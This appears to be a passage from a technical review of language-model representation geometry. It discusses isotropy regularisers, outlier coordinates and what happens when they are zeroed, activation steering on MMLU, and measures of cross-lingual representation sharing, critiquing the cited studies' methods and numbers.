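over all pairs of points, where s is −1 for two points with the same label and +1 otherwise. On their account, isotropy requires maximising the same sum without the signs, so both sums can be at their maximum only if no two points share a label.

A further step connects clusters with linear classifiers. The classifier scores a point x for a class by its dot product with the class's vector c, and

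x · c = ½ (|x|² + |c|² − |x − c|²)

If the lengths are fixed, a higher score means a shorter distance between x and c. Mickus and colleagues infer that the ideal arrangement for a classifier puts all the points of a class in one place.

A two-class example shows how far this holds. The hidden states have 768 coordinates and are split equally between the classes. The class centres are at −a and +a along one direction, and each class has variance 1 in every direction. The best linear classifier uses only the sign of the coordinate along the line between the centres.

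| a | Classification errors | IsoScore | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 5 | practically 0 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 30 | practically 0 | 0.003 | 0.45 |

As Mickus and colleagues say, IsoScore falls and the silhouette score rises as the classes separate. But accurate classification doesn't require tight clusters. At a = 3, the classifier is right 99.87% of the time, even though the points are nearly isotropic and barely cluster. Only the difference between the two class scores affects the decision, so the points can spread freely in the other 767 directions.

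Cross-entropy still falls as the centres move apart, even when every answer is already correct, so training tends to move the model towards the lower rows of the table. The fine-tuned sentiment models score 0.004 to 0.007, close to the bottom row, although outlier coordinates may contribute to this. In the example, a regulariser could bring the centres back from 30 to 10 without causing errors, so the conflict with clustering does not by itself explain why a positive λ hurt the models in the I-STAR experiments.

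Mickus and colleagues note that their argument describes ideal arrangements of the data, not how trained models perform on new data, where they accept that enforcing isotropy could be a reasonable form of regularisation. The argument also doesn't cover deep classifiers with nonlinear layers, but they expect anisotropy to spread to lower layers to some extent because each transformer block adds to the vector it receives.

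Mickus and colleagues suggest that the argument doesn't apply to tasks that need graded comparisons, such as retrieval and sentence similarity, where separate clusters would make similarity scores jump. This fits the gains from correcting vectors after training, but they say they lack a full theoretical explanation for it.

Next-token prediction is another exception. The prediction head is a linear classifier with one class for each vocabulary item, often more than 100,000, while the hidden states have only a few thousand coordinates. The conflict between grouping hidden states into a few clusters and giving them equal variance in every direction is therefore no reason to expect that a language model must be anisotropic to predict well.

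### Continued pre-training for African languages

*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (August 2026) tests the penalties with next-token prediction on current models. Meyer and Buys further trained each of the nine models from their survey on text in ten African languages, one language at a time. They compared ordinary training with training that added either the cosine penalty or I-STAR, in both cases with λ set to 1 and only for the final layer.

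The penalties changed the geometry as intended. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine between final-layer hidden states fell by 0.20 with the cosine penalty but only 0.02 with ordinary training. I-STAR raised that model's IsoScore by 0.027, which corresponds to about 110 additional directions being used evenly. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine penalty lowered the average cosine by 0.20, and I-STAR raised IsoScore by 0.014. Each penalty had little effect on the measure the other targeted.

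Meyer and Buys tested the models on inference, multiple-choice knowledge questions and mathematics in the languages concerned. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

| Model | Before | Ordinary training | With cosine penalty | With I-STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.5 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21.9 | 21.6 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
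| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.9 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.2 | 25.9 | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.0 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 36.2 |

The cosine penalty improved on ordinary training by 0.06 points on average, and I-STAR was 0.02 points worse. Meyer and Buys emphasise the models with at least 4 billion parameters, where the cosine penalty gained 0.1 to 0.4 points in four out of five, all but Qwen3 4B. The small models' results are weak evidence either way, because these models scored close to guessing on the inference and knowledge questions.

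Some individual gains were larger. In mathematics, Gemma 3 12B rose from 15.6% to 16.5% without worked examples in the prompt, but stayed at 28.2% with eight. On the inference test, Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.8 points with five examples and Gemma 3 4B gained 0.8 points with none. Tuning may explain part of those two gains, because Meyer and Buys had used these two models to choose the general training settings, and chose the penalty settings by validation scores on the same inference test in three of the ten languages.

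The results for Qwen3 8B are the most informative about the narrow cone. The cosine penalty lowered the model's average cosine by 0.69, but its average score was only 0.1 points higher than with ordinary training. Greatly reducing the final layer's offset therefore neither hurt performance on these tests nor improved it much.

Meyer and Buys interpret the cosine penalty's lead over I-STAR as a sign that keeping tokens apart matters more than using all directions evenly. The lead averages less than 0.1 points, which is weak support. Meyer and Buys also tried negative values of λ for both penalties and found no benefit, unlike Rudman and Eickhoff. The difference could come from the task, since next-token prediction doesn't favour a few clusters the way two-class fine-tuning does, but the models and the regularised layers differ too.

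Work outside language is also inconclusive. *Degradation of Feature Space in Continual Learning* (Lanza, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) found that an isotropy regulariser didn't help image classifiers that learn new classes in stages and could make them less accurate. *Is isotropy a good proxy for generalization in time series forecasting* (Shelim, Xu and colleagues, 2025) linked greater isotropy to lower forecasting error, but didn't train models to be more isotropic.

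### Isotropy without information about context

In 2025, Balestriero and LeCun proposed SIGReg, a regulariser with a stricter goal than equal variance. It penalises any departure of the whole set of vectors from an isotropic Gaussian, the normal distribution that looks the same from every direction. They designed it for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the vector of a masked part of the input from the visible part. A JEPA can make this task trivial by giving every input the same vector. SIGReg prevents this collapse because identical vectors do not form an isotropic Gaussian.

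Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, prove that vectors can satisfy SIGReg while containing almost no information about context. The covariance of the vectors has two parts:

total covariance = average covariance within a context + covariance of the context means

The first part is variation that the context can't predict, and the second is variation that it can. SIGReg constrains only their sum. For the proof, Dinh and Vo write a vector as

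z = signal(context) + noise

where the signal is never longer than ε, and the noise is independent of the context and normally distributed with variance σ² in every coordinate. As ε shrinks to zero, the distribution of z approaches an isotropic Gaussian, so the penalty vanishes. The information that z shares with the context also vanishes. By a standard bound for Gaussian noise, it is at most ε²/(2σ²) nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With ε at a tenth of σ, this is less than 0.01 bits, however many coordinates the vectors have.

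The proof shows that such vectors are possible, but it doesn't show that training produces them. In a text JEPA, the noise would represent information about the masked words that the visible words don't reveal. An ordinary language model also has a next-token loss, which penalises hidden states that lack information about context. Dinh and Vo predict that adding SIGReg to their own text JEPA would keep its effective rank and cosines healthy, but that its task performance would still be well below BERT's. They leave that experiment to future work.

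They cite results from a related system, LLM-JEPA, that show how much the next-token loss can matter. On a benchmark that pairs text with code, its accuracy was 0% with the JEPA loss alone, 57.3% with the next-token loss alone and 70.4% with both. This comparison tested the JEPA loss, not SIGReg, but it suggests that a penalty on geometry would need to be combined with a next-token loss.

A perfectly isotropic Gaussian geometry would also be a problem for interpretability, because it stays the same under any rotation and an SAE learns only from the distribution of the hidden states. With all its features rotated together, the SAE would reconstruct the hidden states just as well and with just as few active features, so training wouldn't favor directions that match concepts over arbitrary mixtures of them. Equal variance alone doesn't cause this, because hidden states can have a covariance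 proportional to the identity and still contain sparse, non-Gaussian structure for an SAE to find.

### Testing regularised models for interpretability

The experiments with these penalties measured task scores and geometry, so they leave open whether the penalties make a model's features easier to interpret. Rudman and Eickhoff describe isotropic representations as theoretically desirable for interpretability, but their experiments measured task performance and intrinsic dimension.

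*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributes the poor quality of some generated text to anisotropy, and uses contrastive training to make hidden states more isotropic and easier to tell apart. It reports better text on both automatic measures and human evaluation. However, it also introduces a new method for choosing the next token, designed to work with that training, so the combined system's gains can't be attributed to isotropy alone. Better text also doesn't imply that individual directions correspond more closely to concepts.

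To test directly whether an isotropy penalty makes models easier to interpret, researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without the penalty, on the same data and with several random seeds. They could then compare linear probes at equal regularisation and SAEs at equal sparsity, and ask people to rate the features without knowing which model they came from. They would also need to check that the geometry had changed in the layers they examined. Meyer and Buys found that their final-layer penalties had a negligible effect on all other layers, so a probe or SAE trained on a middle layer would see almost the same geometry with or without the penalty. Extending the cosine penalty to more layers did not improve task performance further, but it could still affect interpretability.

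## Outlier coordinates: what removing or rescaling them shows

An isotropy penalty changes every hidden state at once, so it's hard to tell which part of the geometry the model was using. Experiments on outlier coordinates are more precise. A researcher zeroes or rescales a single entry of the hidden state and records the effect on similarity scores and on the model's output, which don't always change together.

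### Coordinates that control cosine similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet and sampled 500,000 random pairs of tokens. They computed each coordinate's share of the average random cosine, as described earlier, then removed the coordinate with the largest share and recomputed the cosines of the same pairs. The last column below gives the squared correlation between the old and new cosines. A value near 0 means that the pairs that were most similar before the removal are mostly not the most similar after it.

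| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Squared correlation after removing the top one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 0.82 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.88 | 97% | 98% | 0.03 |
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% | 1.00 |

In BERT and XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 determines both the general level of the cosines and their ranking. GPT-2's top coordinate supplies most of the average but little of the variation, so its value must be large and fairly steady. Removing more coordinates from GPT-2 lowered the squared correlation to 0.23. (The published tables give identical values for three and five removed coordinates in every transformer layer, which is probably a copying error, so the 0.23 could belong to either.)

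Rescaling is gentler than removal. Timkey and van Schijndel standardised each coordinate, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Unlike whitening, standardizing each coordinate leaves the correlations between coordinates unchanged. It needs only a mean and a standard deviation per coordinate, so it works with far fewer vectors than whitening does.

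To test whether rescaling improved the cosines, they used four collections of word pairs, 4,577 in all, that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. They averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences and calculated the rank correlation between the cosines and the ratings. Standardising raised the correlation in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Centring alone also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates still had a huge variance. Removing the top seven principal components did not help in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2.

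Earlier work had found that the last layers of these models were poor at word similarity. After standardisation, those layers did about as well as the middle layers or better, so they already contained the information about similarity. The result concerns the general meaning of words, because averaging a word's vectors over hundreds of sentences removes most of what context adds.

### Large in the cosine, small in the output

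Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether a model's predictions depend on the coordinates that dominate the cosine. They set one coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, these coordinates had almost no influence on the predictions. In BERT, zeroing a dominant coordinate often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but the size of the change didn't follow the coordinate's share of the cosine.

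A coordinate can dominate the cosine similarity between hidden states whether or not it affects predictions, because its effect on predictions depends on the output embeddings. Suppose that after the final normalisation one coordinate is always 60, while the others each average zero and have a total squared length of 400. The average cosine between random hidden states is then 3,600/4,000, or 0.9, regardless of the output embeddings. If every output embedding has the entry 0.03 in that coordinate, the coordinate adds 1.8 to every logit. The softmax cancels this shift, so zeroing the coordinate doesn't change the predictions. But if frequent tokens have the entry 0.03 and rare tokens −0.03, the coordinate raises the logits of frequent tokens by 3.6 relative to rare ones in every context, which multiplies their odds by about 37.

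### Disabling 48 weights in BERT

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found coordinates that BERT depends on heavily. From the normalisation step that ends each layer, they picked the coordinates whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, numbers 308 and 381. Setting their gains and biases to zero in all 12 layers changes 48 of the model's 110 million weights.

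Disabling a pair of outlier coordinates raised BERT's loss at predicting masked words from 2.30 to 4.53 and RoBERTa's from 1.99 to 7.85. Disabling random pairs left both losses almost unchanged. The size of the disabled weights doesn't fully explain the damage, because when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's 24 largest biases wherever they occurred, along with the matching gains, the loss rose only to 3.42. Disabling weights does the most harm when they are at the same coordinate in layer after layer.

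The table shows the change in task scores, in points. For the last column, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the weights before fine-tuning instead of after.

| Task | Full model | Without 308 | Without 381 | Without both | Without both, before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −2.9 |
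| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | −1.6 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | −1.7 |

Removing the outlier coordinates' weights after fine-tuning lowered the experiment's nine scores by about 22 points on average, while removing them before fine-tuning lowered the scores by 1.5 points. BERT therefore depends on these coordinates once it has been fine-tuned, but it can perform the tasks almost as well without them if it is trained further after they are removed.

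Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a coordinate in one late layer, while Kovaleva and colleagues did so in every layer, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the weights in only the last layer, BERT's performance hardly dropped, and the drop grew as they included earlier layers. GPT-2 was also less affected than BERT. Disabling one coordinate throughout its 770-million-parameter version raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, although disabling six made perplexity more than 300 times higher.

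### The link with token frequency

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the BERT experiment and looked for a cause. They found that the size of coordinates 308 and 381 in a token's hidden state correlates with how often that token occurs in the pre-training data. For 381, the correlation peaks in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the coordinate also does the most harm. For 308, the correlation is strongest in the early layers, but disabling the coordinate harms word prediction most near the end, so frequency can't be the whole explanation for 308.

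The coordinates also affect attention. Tokens with large values in these coordinates tend to be attention sinks, meaning that most other tokens attend to them. In an example that Puccetti and colleagues plotted, this pattern vanished when they disabled both coordinates. BERT may therefore perform worse without the coordinates partly because it loses these sinks.

To test whether token frequency causes outlier coordinates, Puccetti and colleagues pre-trained three small BERT models on altered text. The first model's text had a separator token after every sentence, and disabling the model's worst outlier lowered its MNLI score by 12.7 points. The second model's text had about a tenth as many separators, and the loss was 31.8 points. For the third, they replaced many occurrences of frequent tokens with random rare ones, and the loss was only 2.4 points. The third result supports the frequency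 explanation, though that model also scored lower before the outlier was disabled (76.8% against 79.6%), which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could account for some of its smaller loss. The second result doesn't obviously fit, since making a very frequent token rarer made the outlier more important. They suggest that this model relied more on a single outlier because it had only one. They also found outlier coordinates in a vision transformer, which has no vocabulary.

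Studies of newer decoders show more clearly what the outlier coordinates do in the last layer. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called a coordinate an outlier if its value ranked among the layer's most extreme 1% for at least half of 50,000 text fragments. They then set all the outliers in the last layer to zero and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly.

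| Model | Outliers | Accuracy | Different tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| Llama-8B | 12 | 49.2% → 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% → 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In Pythia-12B, the outliers work much like the coordinate in the example with frequent and rare tokens. They add about 5 to the logit of "the" even where the model predicts "States", and the other 5,084 coordinates have to outweigh them. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outliers, Pythia-12B predicted just 195 different tokens, most often "the" and "a", and was right 4.7% of the time. The outliers therefore act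 as a nearly constant bias towards common words. They could be one place where the model stores the offset, discussed earlier, that the prediction head favours.

Five of the eight models follow this pattern. OPT-13B has the most extreme outliers, on average 29 standard deviations above the mean, but removing them has little effect because their contributions to the logits cancel out. Stable-12B depends on its outliers, but it predicts fewer different tokens without them, so they must serve a different function.

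Without its outliers, BERT also seems to predict frequent tokens more often, whereas most of the decoders predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in model type and in how outliers are defined. The choice of layers probably matters as well. Zeroing the outliers in the last layer removes a direct bias towards frequent tokens, while zeroing them in every layer damages the processing of context, and without context the best guess is a common token.

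### Zeroing coordinates in Gemma and Qwen

In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue that coordinates with extreme values are interpretable units specialised by domain. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, taking 50 questions per subject to select coordinates and another 50 to evaluate them. They zeroed each coordinate in turn at every layer except the input embeddings. Zeroing the coordinate whose removal lowered accuracy most took the average from 56.5% to 42.0% in Gemma-2-2B-IT and from 73.3% to 22.0% in Qwen-3-8B.

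Testing every coordinate this way takes thousands of runs, so they also devised a shortcut based on size. A coordinate's score is

sⱼ = average over layers and questions of | average over tokens of hⱼ |

In Gemma, the 100 highest-scoring coordinates included 89% of the ten most harmful ones. A random choice of 100 from Gemma's 2,304 coordinates would include about 4% of them on average.

The headline figures overstate the harm somewhat, because Roh and colleagues chose the most harmful coordinate separately for each subject, using the same 50 questions they used to measure accuracy. Each question is worth 2 points, so the worst of thousands of coordinates will look bad partly by luck. Choosing coordinates by size avoids this problem because it uses separate questions and no accuracy scores. The table compares the two selection methods in points of accuracy lost.

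| Rank | Gemma, ranked by harm | Gemma, ranked by size | Qwen, ranked by harm | Qwen, ranked by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 51.3 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 34.6 | 49.9 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The largest effects survive. In Qwen, though, they come from a couple of coordinates, and the next ones on the list barely matter.

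An accuracy of 22% is no better than guessing among four options, which suggests a general breakdown rather than the loss of knowledge about one subject. Zeroing a coordinate at every layer can easily cause such a breakdown. In the earlier example of a massive activation, normalisation shrinks the ordinary entries to about 0.03. Without the large entry, they come out near 1, and the token no longer works as an attention sink.

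Zeroing a coordinate also removes both parts of its value, a constant m and a deviation that varies with the text. Setting the coordinate to m instead (with a separate m for the first token) would remove only the deviation. If accuracy held up after that, the model was using the coordinate as a fixed bias, and the damage from zeroing would come mostly from losing m rather than from losing the coordinate's response to particular words.

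Roh and colleagues ran a control for subject. Zeroing the fifth-ranked coordinate for a subject lowered Gemma's score by 3.4 points, while zeroing that of a randomly chosen other subject lowered it by 1.9. The gap was similar at rank 10. This is evidence for some specialisation, but the comparison begins at rank 3, so it leaves out coordinate 334, which does the most damage when zeroed and ranks first for biology, mathematics, chemistry and computer science. Eight of the top ten coordinates are the same for high-school biology and high-school mathematics.

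### How readable the coordinates are

The evidence for readable coordinates comes mainly from lists of the tokens where each coordinate's value, averaged over the layers, is highest. Coordinate 2106 in Gemma is the best example. Its top tokens included "ATP", "respiration", "phosphorylation" and "NAD" in a question about cellular respiration, and "acids", "glycerol" and "fatty" in a question about lipids. Roh and colleagues also had a language model classify the top 100 tokens across a set of questions. For coordinate 2106, 73% of these tokens were biological terms in the biology questions, while 54% were general words in the mathematics questions.

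Those percentages need a baseline, because a biology exam is full of biological terms and the classifier was instructed to prefer the subject's own categories whenever a token was relevant. Measuring the same share among all tokens, or among the top tokens of randomly chosen coordinates, would show how much of the 73% is specific to coordinate 2106.

Roh and colleagues' description of coordinate 334 as a marker of domain and topic is less convincing. In every prompt they show, its value is 2,044 at the start-of-text token and 326 at the word "The" that follows. Topic words have the next highest values, but the coordinate is high everywhere and only slightly higher on them. In the lipids question, its value is 148 at "lipids" and 124 at "hydrophobic", compared with 121 at "the" and 118 at "questions".

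The lists can also mislead because Roh and colleagues select coordinates by absolute size but list the tokens with the highest signed values. In a question about the area of a triangle, the highest value of coordinate 1046, their detector for numbers and symbols, is 0.4, and its tenth-highest is −6.3. The coordinate was probably selected for its large negative values on other tokens, so the digits at the top of the list are where it is closest to zero. It may still carry information about digits, but the word "detector" wrongly suggests that it activates strongly on them.

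Some coordinates appear to change meaning with the subject of the questions. Coordinate 1807 is said to specialise in programming because its top tokens in computer-science questions include variable names and brackets, but in biology and mathematics questions its top tokens are "Answer", "questions" and line breaks. Coordinate 987 is described as a mathematics coordinate in one analysis and a chemistry coordinate in another. It is easier to find a theme in the top tokens from one subject than in those from all subjects. In a fairer test, people would use the descriptions to predict values on new tokens, without knowing which descriptions belonged to outlier coordinates, ordinary coordinates or random directions.

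Roh and colleagues also tested whether steering the largest coordinates improves Gemma's accuracy. For each subject, they subtracted the average hidden state of questions Gemma got wrong from that of questions it got right, then added the resulting vector either to all coordinates or only to the largest ones. Steering only the largest coordinates raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average, compared with 1.5 for steering all of them. It did better than full steering in 34 of 57 subjects, equally well in 18 and worse in 5.

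The selective method's 1.6-point lead over full steering is less than one question per subject, and tuning explains much of it. Each method's score was the best from ten steering strengths, but the selective method was also tuned over five numbers of coordinates, so its score was the best of 50 settings instead of 10. With the number fixed at 100, it gained 1.47 points, slightly less than the 1.51 from full steering. With 500, more than a fifth of all coordinates, it gained 2.07. The experiment did not test randomly chosen coordinates, so even a real advantage could come from steering fewer coordinates, regardless of which ones.

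### Distorting the measure and serving the model

A coordinate can distort a similarity measure whether or not the model needs it. Kovaleva and colleagues report that BERT's hidden states became relatively uniform when they disabled coordinates 308 and 381, but the same edit ruined BERT's task scores. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, some coordinates distort the measure but contribute almost nothing to the predictions. The two effects can differ because cosine similarity reflects only how large a coordinate's values are, while the output depends on the weights that later steps apply to them.

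Large coordinates are therefore good candidates for testing, but their size doesn't reveal their function. Where researchers have identified a function, as in the last layers of Pythia-12B and similar decoders, the coordinates consistently bias the model towards predicting common words. This bias is useful for prediction but irrelevant to whether two texts mean the same thing. Standardising a copy of the hidden states removes the bias from the comparison without changing the model itself.

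## Similarity measures and steering vectors in an anisotropic space

Researchers use hidden states to compute the cosine between two texts, to measure how similarly a model represents different languages, and to find steering vectors by averaging. An offset or a dominant direction distorts only some of these results. Correcting a copy of the hidden states helps only if the result depends on what the correction removes.

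### Four measures of sharing between languages

Holmström and colleagues compared four measures of how much a multilingual model shares representations across languages. They ran 1,012 sentences, each in ten languages, through 21 models from the BLOOM, XGLM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families. OPT's training text was almost all English.

Two of the measures, CKA (centred kernel alignment) and ANC (average neuron-wise correlation), compare translations. Both start by averaging the hidden states of each sentence into one vector. Let X hold these vectors for one language and Y for another, with one row per sentence and every column centred. Then

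CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

ANC = (1/d) · Σ |corr(Xⱼ, Yⱼ)|

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is high if the sentences that resemble each other in one language also do so in the other. ANC takes one coordinate at a time and correlates its values across the translated sentences.

The other two measures use 10,000 individual tokens per language and don't need translations. The mixture score, which the paper calls GMM dominance per token, works as follows:

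1. Find the principal components of all the tokens together, and keep enough of them to hold 98% of the variance (at least two).
2. Fit one normal distribution to each language's tokens in this reduced space.
3. Calculate the share of tokens that are more probable under another language's distribution than under their own.

Interlingual local overlap (ILO) keeps the full hidden state. For every token, it finds the five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. B is the share of a language's tokens whose neighbours include at least three other languages, and R is the share of the other languages that appear at least once among those neighbours. The score is 2BR/(B + R), averaged over languages. It is 0 when languages never mix and would be about 0.96 if they mixed completely.

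To see which measure predicts useful sharing, Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification, and tested it in up to nine other languages. The transfer score is the average result. The table shows one or two models from each family.

| Model | Mixture score | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer | Components for 98% of variance | Average random cosine |
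|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 20 | 0.86 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.95 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3,477 | 0.99 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1,702 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.99 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 2 | 0.99 |

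The measures give the most conflicting results for XGLM-4.5B. It has the same mixture score as OPT-6.7B, but its ILO is higher than BLOOM-7.1B's and its transfer is only a little lower than BLOOM-7.1B's.

### Why the mixture score fails

In every model with a high mixture score, two components hold 98% of the variance at the layer where the score peaks. Holmström and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the language from the full hidden state, from the components the mixture score keeps, and from the directions it discards. The probes on the full state were at least 96% accurate at every layer of every model. In the layers with high mixture scores, accuracy was at chance on the two components and 96 to 99% on the discarded directions, as described earlier for Qwen3-8B. These layers were 7 to 19 in BLOOM-7.1B, 1 to 28 in SmolLM3-3B, and the middle layers in all the Qwen3 models.

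A high mixture score therefore comes from a plane that contains almost no information about language. With ten languages and equally many tokens from each, a token's own language would be the most probable about one time in ten by chance, giving a score of 0.9. Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B score close to this, at 0.90 and 0.89.

When many components remain, the score fails in the opposite direction. XGLM-4.5B keeps 1,702 components, so each language's covariance matrix has about 1.4 million separate entries to estimate from 10,000 tokens. The fit adapts to those particular tokens, so if the same tokens are used for fitting and scoring, as the formulas imply, each one looks more probable under the distribution it helped to fit. Even if all ten languages had the same normal distribution, a token would typically be about e¹⁷⁵ times more probable under its own language's fitted distribution than under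 another's, and the score would be 0. The mixture score may therefore depend more on the number of components than on the languages.

Massive activations are a likely source of the two dominant components. If the hidden states of first tokens, which have extremely large norms, account for nearly all the variance, the leading component mainly separates first tokens from all others, regardless of language. Repeating the analysis without first tokens and delimiters would test this.

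Holmström and colleagues say that language identity moved to the discarded directions. If massive activations are responsible, it need not have moved at all, because a direction with far more variance could have pushed it down the ranking. The same doubt applies to their report that sharing emerges abruptly during training. In BLOOM-1.1B, the mixture score jumped from 0.13 to 0.79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000, which could mean that a dominant direction appeared. They note in their appendix that ILO rose more gradually in BLOOM. Instruction tuning of BLOOM-560M likewise raised the mixture score from 0.21 to 0.84 but ILO only from 0.25 to 0.37.

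### What CKA and ANC respond to

CKA stayed between 0.58 and 0.73 in all 21 models, even though OPT shares little between languages. CKA centres every column before comparing them, so a common offset can't affect it. This contradicts Holmström and colleagues' explanation that the narrow range comes from the shared direction of the cone.

Unequal variance can distort CKA, because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. If one direction has a variance of 90 and 1,000 others have 0.01 each, the large one accounts for 90% of the variance but over 99.99% of ‖XᵀX‖². CKA then measures little more than agreement along that direction. If each sentence's vector is an average over its tokens, including the first, that direction may mostly reflect sentence length, because averaging over more tokens shrinks the contribution of the first token's huge values. Translations tend to have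 similar lengths, so CKA between sentences and their translations would be high for reasons unrelated to meaning.

In models without dominant directions, the small number of sentences can inflate CKA instead. For two unrelated sets of n vectors, CKA is roughly P/(P + n), where P is the participation ratio. With 1,012 sentences and a participation ratio of 1,000, that is about 0.5. OPT's 0.58 may therefore be only slightly above the score for unrelated vectors.

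ANC avoids some of these problems. A correlation subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so an offset has no effect and a single outlier coordinate counts no more than any other. A dominant direction that mixes many coordinates could still raise most of the correlations.

### Which measure predicts transfer

The table gives rank correlations with the transfer score across the 21 models. The third column gives the correlations after Holmström and colleagues adjusted for the number of parameters. The fourth column gives the number of tasks with a significant correlation. For the last column, they shuffled the transfer scores among models of the same family 10,000 times and calculated how often the shuffled scores gave a correlation at least as high as the real scores did.

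| Measure | Correlation | Adjusted for size | Tasks | Within-family p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Mixture score | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

ILO is the only measure that passes all three checks, so they recommend it. Without OPT, its correlation falls to 0.78, still higher than the mixture score's (0.66) and ANC's (0.64).

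However, none of the checks controls for size and family together. In BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3, ILO ranks each family's five models by size, so within those families it can't predict anything that the parameter count doesn't. XGLM is the only family where the two rankings differ, and there transfer has a correlation of −0.10 with ILO and 0.90 with size (the latter calculated from the published scores). Five models are too few to be conclusive, but the within-family result could be entirely due to size.

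Comparing languages inside a single model avoids both problems. In 20 of the 21 models, languages with a higher ILO also had better transfer, with a median correlation of 0.68. ANC between each language and English correlated slightly more strongly with transfer, with a median of 0.77. The amount of training text in each language could still explain both results.

Anisotropy didn't distinguish models that transferred well from those that transferred poorly. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 are strongly anisotropic and have the best transfer scores, but OPT-6.7B has the same average random cosine as Qwen3-8B and one of the lower transfer scores.

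### Why centring barely changes the best measure

Peak ILO changed little when Holmström and colleagues subtracted the mean from the hidden states of all tokens, even though ILO depends on cosine similarity and so could be sensitive to an offset. The change averaged 0.003 and never exceeded 0.010.

The geometry suggests why. Let two hidden states be μ + u and μ + v, where the offset μ is much longer than the deviations u and v. Then approximately

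1 − cosine = |u⊥ − v⊥|² / (2|μ|²)

where u⊥ and v⊥ are the parts of the deviations at right angles to μ. The denominator is the same for every pair. The offset therefore pushes all the cosines towards 1 but leaves their order dependent on the distances between deviations, and ILO uses only the order. After centring, the cosine ranks pairs by the angle between their deviations instead. The two rankings mostly agree if the deviations have similar lengths.

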